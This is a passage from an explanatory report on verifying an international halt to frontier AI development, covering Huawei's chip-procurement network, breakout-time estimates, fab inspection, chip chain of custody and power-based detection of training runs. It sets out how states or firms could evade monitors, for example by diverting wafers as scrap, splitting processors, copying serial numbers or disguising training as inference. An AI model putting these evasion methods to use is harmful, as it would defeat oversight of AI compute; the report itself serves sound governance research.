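The images showed that Pengjin High-Tech, which the United States had not blacklisted, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced processors. Pensun, also not blacklisted, had a new fab next to SMIC. Both companies could import nearly all Western equipment and might then pass it to their neighbours. SemiAnalysis estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest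 buyer. More than half the equipment came from American companies.

Outsiders noticed the buildings fairly early. The United States blacklisted PXW in December 2022, and Bloomberg reported on a wider network in August 2023. The detailed map appeared about two years after the spending began, and even then the list of connected companies was incomplete. Intelligence agencies may have known more, and known it earlier.

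Learning what the fabs made was much harder. SMIC had two fabs joined by a bridge, with an automatic track that could carry wafers between them. The United States restricted one because it made advanced chips, while the other could import equipment for older ones. Satellite photographs could show the bridge but not which wafers crossed it. As late as September 2025, estimates of what Huawei's fabs might produce rested partly on unconfirmed reports.

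Most of the firm evidence about Chinese chip production has come from examining finished products. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips went into bitcoin-mining machines that were on sale in 2021. The research company TechInsights took one apart and identified the process in July 2022, about a year later. Even a fab's owner can be mistaken about who its chips are for. Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers, containing more than 2.9 million Ascend processors, from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. The scheme became public in late 2024 after a teardown found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei chip.

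If a government kept secret chips in its own data centres, laboratories could not get any to take apart. Diversion within a known fab is therefore a more serious danger than a hidden factory, and only inspectors with access to the production line could reliably detect such diversion.

Huawei's experience is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. The network disguised who owned the fabs but made little effort to hide the buildings, and it bought machines from foreign companies that publish their sales by country. A state determined to cheat could hide more and buy its machines at home. The Shenzhen EUV project stayed out of the news for most of a year after its prototype was complete, and Reuters reported that some of its engineers worked under false names. But nobody had a right to inspect Huawei's sites, and no treaty protected or rewarded employees who reported them.

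### Breakout time and the Iran deal

An agreement can work even if cheating is possible, as long as other governments have time to detect it and respond. Negotiators measure this margin as breakout time, the time a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability.

The idea shaped the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two to three months. They wanted to extend this to at least a year. The basic calculation is

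breakout time = work still to be done ÷ work done per month

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work. The deal let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each doing a little under one unit a year, so they would have needed about thirteen months. Starting with partly enriched uranium would have been faster, so the deal also cut Iran's stock of it from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The calculation covered only the uranium, and building a usable weapon would have taken longer.

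The margin shrank after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, because Iran then installed better centrifuges and enriched more uranium. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the same approach to an AI pause. Governments would limit models and chips so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from what is allowed to a gravely dangerous system, such as one that can improve itself without human help or one that can help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is this long because AI progress is much harder to predict than uranium enrichment, and if the margin turned out shorter than planned, there might still be one year to react.

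Negotiators could trade one limit against another. A pause that allowed twice as many chips might have the same breakout time if it allowed only weaker models. According to the proposal, AI might be fully able to improve itself within one to two years at the current pace, so freezing everything in place would leave too little time. It therefore suggests destroying the weights of the most capable existing models. The proposal does not work out how to control chips, so it gives no breakout time for production.

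### Four estimates for chip production

For production, the calculation can be written as

T = R + L + N ÷ P

where R is the time before the first wafer starts, L is the time from wafer start to finished chip, N is the number of chips needed and P is the monthly output. The estimates below take N as 100,000 H100-equivalents and L as five months, the lag that Epoch AI uses. The other values are assumptions, and all the cases assume that the country has enough memory.

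| Case | Assumptions | Time to 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting an idle leading-edge fab | Staff and machines still in place; a year to the first finished chips; output then a quarter of the 2025 world rate | About 12 months |
| Switching an older-node line from phone chips to AI chips | 7-nanometre-class process already working; one month to switch; 5,000 wafers a month | About 8 months |
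| Expanding an older-node line | Same process and output; 6 to 12 months to install and adjust new machines in an existing building | 13 to 19 months |
| Building a chain from nothing | No imported machines and no domestic toolmakers | 10 to 20 years or more |

Once the leading-edge fab was running again, it would need less than two weeks to make the 100,000 H100-equivalents. An older-node line would be slower per wafer but could start sooner, because its engineers would never have stopped working. Memory could delay the older-node line, which would have to make about 200,000 Ascend 950s to reach the same total. At their average 2026 rate of production for Huawei, Chinese factories would need about ten months to make enough HBM for that many chips. A stockpile of HBM would remove the delay.

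The estimate for building from nothing rests on two precedents. ASML had help from suppliers in several countries, yet 13 years passed between its delivery of the first experimental EUV machines in 2006 and chipmakers' first use of EUV in mass production in 2019. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known lithography company, was founded in 2002, but China began producing immersion DUV machines only in 2026. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that building the entire supply chain domestically would be incredibly difficult and costly for any country, including the United States.

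Installing the chips and training a model would add perhaps six months in each case. Even so, the breakout time for a country with an existing fab would be shorter than the two to three years that the September 2026 proposal requires, and about as long as TechInsights took to identify SMIC's 7-nanometre chips. Countries that have no chip industry would need many years to build up production. China, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would need that long only if they dismantled their advanced lines. If they kept those lines, the halt would depend on inspectors who could spot a restart within weeks.

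### Would such small production matter?

Supporters of a halt can reply that older or secret production lines would make chips too slowly to produce a dangerous system. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a line making 60,000 a month would take more than two years to match that. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

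This is a good reply for the first year or two of a halt, but it weakens over time because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 H100-equivalents at the start would need about 3,000 after five years, or about 260 wafers from a line like SMIC's. A small research fab could process those in a few weeks.

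The breakout time would therefore shrink even if nobody built a new factory. Under the September 2026 proposal, the limits would tighten whenever someone leaked a better method. For chip production, this would mean closing or inspecting ever smaller and older lines, including some that make processors for cars and network equipment.

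## How inspectors would check a chip factory

If the main chipmaking countries kept their advanced fabs open for phone and car chips, a halt would depend on inspectors noticing within weeks that a line had switched to AI chips. This is much harder than confirming that a fab has closed. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness rating to verifying that a fab has closed, but only their middle rating to inspecting working fabs. They also write that rival states could easily check for themselves that nobody is making new frontier chips, but this is true only if the fabs are closed.

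*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives a higher rating, judging the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs to be highly feasible in under a year. Scher co-wrote both papers, and the difference comes mostly from their scales. In *Mechanisms*, "High" means that there is no major technological hurdle, while Barnett and colleagues use "Medium" for anything that would take significant effort to implement. Fab inspection fits both descriptions because it needs little new technology but a great deal of organisation. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

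### Confirming that a fab has closed

A working fab looks very different from a closed one. Tankers bring gases and chemicals, thousands of people arrive for each shift, and the cooling plant gives off heat day and night. Satellites can record most of this. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, lists heat imaging and energy monitoring among the methods a government can use without the other side's permission.

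An idle fab still uses electricity if its owner plans to reopen it, because the fans, pumps and cooling keep running. These take roughly half of a fab's power, so a plant that drew 60 megawatts in production might still draw 30 when idle. If the owner secretly restarted a twentieth of the machines, the load would rise by only about 1.5 megawatts, which an analyst could easily mistake for the effect of warm weather.

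Limited access to a fab would remove most of the doubt about whether it is operating. Inspectors could put numbered seals on the power supplies of the lithography machines and return every few weeks to check them. A fab cannot print any layer of a chip without lithography, so inspectors could seal only these few dozen machines and leave the thousands of others alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses tamper-evident seals on nuclear material.

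The table lists the main ways to watch a fab from outside, with the ratings from *Mechanisms*.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | New buildings, deliveries, power lines | Changes inside an existing building | High, under 1 year |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden lines, false records | Anything that nobody is willing to report | High, under 1 year |
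| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of machines and materials | Purchases through shell companies or from domestic suppliers | High, under 1 year |
| Tracking of machines, parts and materials | More capacity than a country has declared | Stockpiled or home-made equipment | Medium, 1 to 3 years |

These methods also help against undeclared fabs, but only an informant could tell an outsider what a declared fab is making. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking. Equipment records have a similar weakness. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. By the estimate given earlier, one EUV machine can handle about 80,000 wafers a year, enough to make processors for three million H100s. The maximum for a phone-chip fab with twenty such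 machines would be far too high to be useful.

### Looking for a few hundred wafers

The number of chips, or dies, that fit on a round wafer is approximately

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer in millimetres and S is the area of one chip in square millimetres. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the chip, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and the H100's 814 square millimetres, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 chips.

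A fab with perfect yield would need about 160 wafers to make 10,000 H100 processors. With a yield of 60 per cent, it would need about 265. (That yield is higher than the 44 per cent given earlier for defect-free H100s because Nvidia can sell chips with some faulty blocks switched off.) TSMC's largest plants can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month, so 265 wafers are about 0.27 per cent of one plant's monthly output, or two hours' production. The processors for 100,000 H100s would take about 2,650 wafers, or 19 hours' production. Spread over a year, they would be only 0.22 per cent of the plant's output.

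The wafers are also easy to move. Fabs carry them in boxes of 25, so 265 wafers would fill eleven boxes and fit in a van. Once cut from the wafers, the silicon for 10,000 processors weighs about 15 kilograms. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors stood at the gates of each other's missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as a precedent for monitoring fabs, but acknowledges that nobody can easily tell what a chip does by looking at it. Inspectors at a fab's gate would have to search bags as well as lorries, and would need a way to identify any chips they found.

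### What inspectors could check inside

**Masks and design files.** Masks are a good place for inspectors to start, because no fab can mass-produce a chip without a set of masks made for that chip, and there are far fewer masks than wafers. In 2024, TSMC processed millions of wafers but made 11,878 different products, most of them on older processes.

A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at once, or 858 square millimetres. The H100 takes up nearly all of this area, so each of its masks carries one copy of the circuit. The A17 Pro phone processor covers 104 square millimetres, so its masks have room for several copies. Inspectors could tell these masks apart by sight, but they would need the design file to identify an AI processor that had been divided into pieces the size of a phone chip. The file records the shapes on every layer, and software could use it to measure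 the chip's area, estimate its transistor count and search for large, repeated blocks of matrix circuits. Mask makers already have machines that find errors by comparing a finished mask with its design file, and inspectors could use them to confirm that a mask matches an approved design.

A cheating fab could order a second, secret set of masks from another workshop. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for EUV masks, so inspectors could account for the blanks. The tools for all these checks exist, but rival governments have not agreed on how to use them on each other's designs.

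Inspectors would compare the number of blank wafers delivered with the total in production, shipped and scrapped. Fabs already keep most of the necessary records, because each wafer is engraved with an ID number and the factory's software logs every machine that processes it. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection, including inventory audits, as "High".

Scrap is the weak point in wafer accounting, because a fab could divert good wafers and report them as scrapped. If a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month scrapped 2 per cent of them but reported 3 per cent, it could divert 1,000 wafers a month. That is enough for about 38,000 H100 processors, so the fab could supply a 100,000-chip cluster in less than three months. The IAEA has a similar problem at large plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within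 1 per cent, the accounts cannot rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can count wafers exactly, however, and could require the fab to keep every scrapped wafer and crush it in front of them.

A wafer of Apple's A17 Pro phone chips holds roughly 610 small chips, while a wafer of Nvidia's H100 AI chips holds 63 large ones. The difference is visible to the naked eye after the first few layers. Advanced fabs move wafers between machines in boxes on automatic tracks, so a camera above the track could photograph each box's contents whenever a machine opened it. This would be far better than relying on the factory's records, because falsifying a record would not change the pattern on the wafer. Someone could still cheat by splitting an AI processor into smaller chips or feeding the inspectors old pictures.

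Inspectors could therefore take some wafers off the line and examine the circuits under a microscope. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips midway through production to confirm that they contain any controls required by an agreement. The same sampling could detect banned chips. If a fraction f of the wafers is illegal and inspectors choose n wafers at random, the chance that they find at least one illegal wafer is

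P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the example above, 2,650 of the 1.2 million wafers made in a year were illegal, so f is 0.0022. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one illegal wafer during the year, inspectors would have to examine about 1,360 wafers, or 26 a week. This is practical, but the first discovery would take about four months on average. A fab that rushed through all 2,650 wafers in one day might finish them before an inspector picked one. Photographs of every wafer are therefore more useful for a quick warning, while microscopes are more useful for catching a carefully disguised design.

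**Resident inspectors.** Resident inspectors could change the sampling plan without notice, follow a suspicious box and question staff. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so four posts at each of thirty sites would require 600 inspectors. The IAEA has fewer than 300 inspectors for more than 700 nuclear facilities, though it seldom needs to watch a facility continuously. The salaries of 600 inspectors would still be very small compared with the cost of a single fab.

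The engineers who run a production line are more likely than a visitor to notice an unfamiliar product. Wasil and colleagues propose protecting and paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and three people shared $83 million after they exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Money may not be enough if the employee's own government has ordered the violation and can stop the employee from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular in-person interviews, so that every employee can speak to an inspector without having to seek one out.

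### Memory and packaging

A finished AI chip usually needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, so a cheat would have to go unnoticed on at least two more production lines. An H100 has five stacks of HBM, each with eight memory chips, so 10,000 H100s need 400,000 memory chips. Each memory chip is about 110 square millimetres, so roughly 580 fit on a wafer. Making them would take about 690 wafers with perfect yield, or 1,150 with a 60 per cent yield. This is more than four times as many as the processors need.

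Packaging plants are an even better place to look, because a halt would leave them with little legal work. At the end of 2025, TSMC could package about 70,000 wafers a month with its CoWoS method, and the four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 90 per cent of this capacity. All other customers would need about 7,000 wafers a month. A packaging wafer has room for 25 to 30 modules of the H100's size, so 10,000 modules would take about 330 to 400 wafers, or about 5 per cent of the permitted work. That share is about twenty times as large as in the processor fab, where the same 10,000 chips would be 0.27 per cent of a month's production. Governments could increase the share further by closing most of the packaging lines.

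Packaging checks depend on the chips going through a known plant. A country could store bare processors until it had built its own packaging line. It could also choose a design without high-bandwidth memory, as Groq did, or use slower memory, as Huawei did in half of its 2026 chips. Packaging checks would catch an attempt to produce today's leading chips at existing plants, but inspectors would still have to watch the processor fab to catch everything else.

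### The processors TSMC made for Huawei

A wafer count can miss who the chips are for. Huawei, for example, obtained processors from TSMC through Sophgo, even though the United States had since 2020 barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence. According to two unnamed people cited by Reuters and reported by TechSpot, Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which submitted it to TSMC as its own order.

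Estimates of the number of processors vary. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, a figure of more than two million. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimates nearly three million, in line with the 2.9 million given earlier. Each processor covers about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer, and 2.9 million would have taken at least 36,000 wafers.

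That is more than 130 times the 265 wafers in the earlier example. TSMC did not have to hide any of them. It had presumably recorded and invoiced them as an ordinary order, so an inspector who checked only the wafer accounts would have found nothing wrong.

TechInsights exposed the scheme in the autumn of 2024 by taking apart a Huawei Ascend 910B. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers advanced processors often used for AI, and blacklisted Sophgo two months later. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei and said it had given TSMC evidence of this.

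In April 2025, TSMC faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion. American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, and Huawei had obtained about $500 million of wafers. The US government had taken no official action against TSMC by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Seagate paid a proportionally much smaller penalty in 2023, $300 million for sending Huawei $1.1 billion of hard drives.

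None of these measures recovered the processors. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that, a year after the discovery, TechInsights found TSMC processors in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. They were packaged with an older type of HBM. TSMC had sold bare processors and someone else had joined them to the memory, so an inspector in TSMC's packaging plants would have missed them too.

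Under a production halt, TSMC would have had to refuse the design whoever ordered it, so inspectors would need to prove only that the processor was above the threshold, not that Sophgo was acting for Huawei. They could not rely on the customer's word about the processor's performance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that fabs had great difficulty detecting customers who understated it.

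The customer's identity would still matter in two situations. If the agreement allowed replacements for failed chips, a front company could apply for some and pass them to a banned buyer. A designer could also split a large processor into smaller ones, each below the threshold, and have a different company order each one. Inspectors would have to find out who owned each customer and compare designs across customers, as well as checking each design.

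American regulators have gradually adopted stricter checks since the case. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security began presuming that advanced chips are controlled AI chips. According to the law firm WSGR, designers who want to overcome this presumption must supply information about the end user, which the fab passes on to the government. A fab can also vouch for a chip's transistor count or lack of HBM if it packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries. Regulators can then check a fact about the physical chip as well as the customer's description of it.

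The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 went further. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that fabs can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that TSMC responded by stopping some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below until the customers obtained American licences. Samsung did the same. The rule also affected phone chips, because it restricted how companies could prove that a chip was not for AI. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) cites an industry source who expected the United States to license phone chips but feared that the delay would disrupt production considerably.

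Under a production halt, inspectors would have to presume that every customer's chips were banned until shown otherwise. They would need enough staff to approve ordinary phone, car and television chips quickly, or governments would soon face pressure to relax the checks.

### From the fab to the data centre

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who holds an item and where. Even a complete halt in production would require one for the unfinished wafers and stored processors left over from before the halt. An agreement that allowed replacements would require one permanently.

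The record would begin with the wafer's engraved number. After the wafer is cut up, the fab would report how many processors passed testing and how many it rejected. Inspectors would seal the good ones in numbered containers and supervise the destruction of the rest. The packaging plant would open the containers on camera and account for every processor and memory stack. Each finished module would receive its own identifier, and the record would track it through the server factory and the shipper until inspectors found it installed in a registered data centre. Checking how the owner uses it there is a separate task.

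At each transfer, inspectors can compare the sender's count with the receiver's. If a fab ships 38 good processors from a wafer and the packaging plant receives 36, inspectors know where to look for the missing two. The comparison fails if both companies take orders from the same government, so inspectors should do at least some of the counting themselves.

Inspectors would also struggle to identify individual chips reliably. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined cheat can defeat ordinary serial numbers, for instance by copying a registered chip's number onto an unregistered one. A secret key stored inside the chip would be harder to copy. Many AI chips have one, but nobody knows whether it would withstand an attack by a state that physically possesses the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect reliable identification to take one to three years. Until then, inspectors would have to depend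 on seals, cameras and surprise counts.

Other industries already track individual items on a large scale. American law, for example, requires drug companies to trace prescription medicines by the package. But a diverted package of medicine is useful only for the pills in it, whereas a few thousand diverted processors could be enough for a banned training run, so a chip register would need far fewer errors than commercial tracking systems usually have.

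### Trade secrets and military chips

Inspectors could learn much that a chipmaker wants to keep secret. TSMC's machine settings and defect records contain the knowledge that keeps it ahead of its rivals, and the design files it holds belong to customers such as Apple and Qualcomm. Taiwan treats the most advanced chipmaking methods as a matter of national security. In August 2025 its prosecutors charged three engineers over the theft of secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process. A halt run jointly by the United States and China might require Taiwan to admit Chinese inspectors to TSMC's factories.

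An inspector who took home the knowledge that raises a fab's yield could hurt the company and also help another country build up its own chip production. The inspections would then make the industry less concentrated, and that concentration is the reason for halting production at the fabs.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls the general problem a "transparency-security tradeoff". One of its proposals is a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by the parties, where each could run checks on the other's secrets. A similar room at a fab could hold a computer with no outside connection. The fab would load a design file, the computer would calculate whether the chip was above the threshold, and inspectors would see only the answer and a digital fingerprint of the file. They could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the masks came from the same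 design. Both sides would have to trust the hardware, but the board warns that the confidential-computing features in today's chips would probably not withstand every state's attacks.

Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country examine chip designs under strict security rules. To protect trade secrets, Wasil and colleagues would give inspectors only limited access. This has worked under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a factory cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. A fab could similarly cover its control screens and let inspectors measure the size and pattern of the chips, which don't reveal the machines' settings.

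Uranium enrichment is an even closer comparison. A centrifuge plant that makes fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs, and its owners do not want outsiders to study the centrifuges. In the early 1980s the countries that used this technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. These visits were enough to confirm that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make bomb material. Switching a chip line to another product leaves fewer visible signs, so fab inspectors would need more frequent access and a way to examine the wafers.

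Military chips would be the hardest to inspect. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the US armed forces, and Washington would be very reluctant to show those designs to Chinese inspectors. China would presumably be as reluctant to reveal its own. But if military production lines were exempt from inspection, even a line processing 1,000 wafers a month could make the processors for about 38,000 H100s each month.

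Governments could require military chips to use older processes, but armed forces would object, and some older processes can still make banned chips. A better compromise might be to keep HBM and advanced packaging out of closed military lines and let inspectors weigh and count what enters and leaves, without seeing the designs. A military line could still secretly make AI chips with memory on the processor, like Groq's. Each side would have to accept that risk or open some of its most secret factories to the other.

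## Why a training run is harder to check than a factory

A fab inspector looks for a banned object and can put a suspicious wafer under a microscope, while an inspector enforcing a limit on training has to detect a banned use of legal chips. The second inspector has to establish that the chips are training a model and not doing inference or research that the agreement permits, find all of them, and work out how many operations the run has taken in total. The run's only product is a file of weights that fits on a hard drive, and the chips look the same afterwards.

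Research on the problem largely began with Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. Shavit saw no easily observable difference between permitted and forbidden training, and therefore proposed collecting evidence from the chips themselves. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory for inspectors to retrieve. The chips' owner would keep a transcript of each training run, detailed enough to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could acquire many untracked chips.

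If the snapshots were trustworthy, inspectors could find a large run by sampling chips. If a company had 1.7 million chips and used 100,000 of them for a secret run, an inspector who checked 50 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the run. But the company, or its government, physically controls the chips and could try to falsify the snapshots. The design also covers only chips that inspectors know about.

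According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must confirm that declared work is described truthfully and follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper describes six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could use the last three fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. A state could probably get around the chip features and devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

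### Telling training from inference

Epoch AI notes that the same data centres may be used for experiments, training and everyday service. An operator can switch a chip from one job to another by loading different software. Unlike everyday service, training also requires a chip to calculate and apply adjustments to the model's weights, and these extra steps change how much current the chip draws from moment to moment.

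In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not used to develop it. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

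Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The software still detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary inference, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule specifically for detecting the update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

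In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach and trained the software only on the declared work, so that it would flag everything else. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.

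The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the software missed one kind of hidden run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

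Sensors on every chip might be unnecessary. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then all slow down while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that tracks this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. The meter detected at least 96 per cent of runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

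Only one of eight disguises, varying the amount of work in each cycle, worked well against the meter. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model. These results come from simulated data centres. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter.

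Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that checking known chips for a large training run "appears difficult". Newer experiments suggest this was somewhat too pessimistic for sites where inspectors can install their own sensors. But nobody has yet tested the methods on a real data centre whose operator knows how the detector works, and they help only at sites inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, has the same limit and treats undeclared computers as out of scope.

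### Measuring a run and judging its purpose

A cap on training limits the total number of operations, so inspectors would need to know how much training took place, not just that some did. The operator could declare what every chip did, and inspectors could verify enough of those declarations that the unverified chip time would be too short for a forbidden run.

A low cap leaves inspectors very little room for error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a cap of 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent efficiency, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, so they would reach the cap in less than 1 per cent of that time. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's time.

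Inspectors could check a declared job by repeating part of it on computers that both sides trust. This requires access to the developer's code and weights, which governments may regard as among their most sensitive secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore also suggest limiting how fast data can leave each group of chips. Such a limit would still let a chatbot send its answers, which take up only a few bytes per word, but it would hinder training a model across several groups, which have to exchange adjustments to billions of weights.

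Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with each group able to send and receive only 125 kilobytes a second. Loading a model with 405 billion weights at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a faster connection. By their rough estimate, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication as inference. Known methods might reduce this 10,000-fold, but training would still need 150 times as much as inference. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have such a system ready in under two years.

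This limit would be much less effective against some forms of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training run. They may fine-tune the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the computer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference and can take up most of the computing time, so the work could look to an inspector mostly like a permitted service with occasional weight updates. The H200 experiments covered only ordinary training and fine-tuning, so they do not show whether sensors would recognise reinforcement learning.

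Post-training can also be short. The Institute's draft sets a lower limit of 10²³ operations for it, which 100,000 H100s could reach in about 42 minutes. A rule that covered only the main training run would be easier to check, but developers could still make their existing models considerably more capable.

Research is even harder to police because many experiments are small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing power. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors have a better chance of detecting later experiments. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need far more chips to find out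 which ones still work.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions and considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising against secret projects. Both depend partly on people who might talk. If AI systems can eventually do most of the research, a secret project will need far fewer people, and inspectors will depend even more on finding its chips.

### Runs spread over many sites

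Developers normally keep the chips for a training run close together because the chips have to exchange so much data. With newer methods, each site can train its own copy of a model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modelled runs spread over sites too small to need registration under any existing or proposed rule. In the modelling, these runs could exceed the main legal limits on training, though at a higher cost than in a single data centre. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread out than the main training run.

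Rahman's conclusion relies on a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind produced a model with about 72 billion weights and used roughly a hundredth of the computing power that Rahman thinks feasible. Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows, so the most powerful models would be especially expensive to train this way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep improving, inspectors could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. It quotes Mueller, a sceptic who describes AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of the world's computer networks. That seems too strong, because although his argument is a good objection to searching for very large buildings, a register of individual chips would still work however widely an owner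 scattered them. Rahman recommends such a register, combined with whistleblower programmes and surprise inspections, because a scattered run needs more chips in total than a concentrated one.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives governments three problems to solve:

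- preventing forbidden work at sites that inspectors already monitor
- making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites
- finding existing chips that their owners have not declared.

A review of eight proposals for international agreements found that they focus mostly on monitored sites. It then examined how well each kind of control would work as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

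At monitored sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and repeat calculations. If doubts remained, they could cut the power to the whole site. Smaller sites would make monitoring more expensive but would not prevent it, because inspectors would still have access to every chip.

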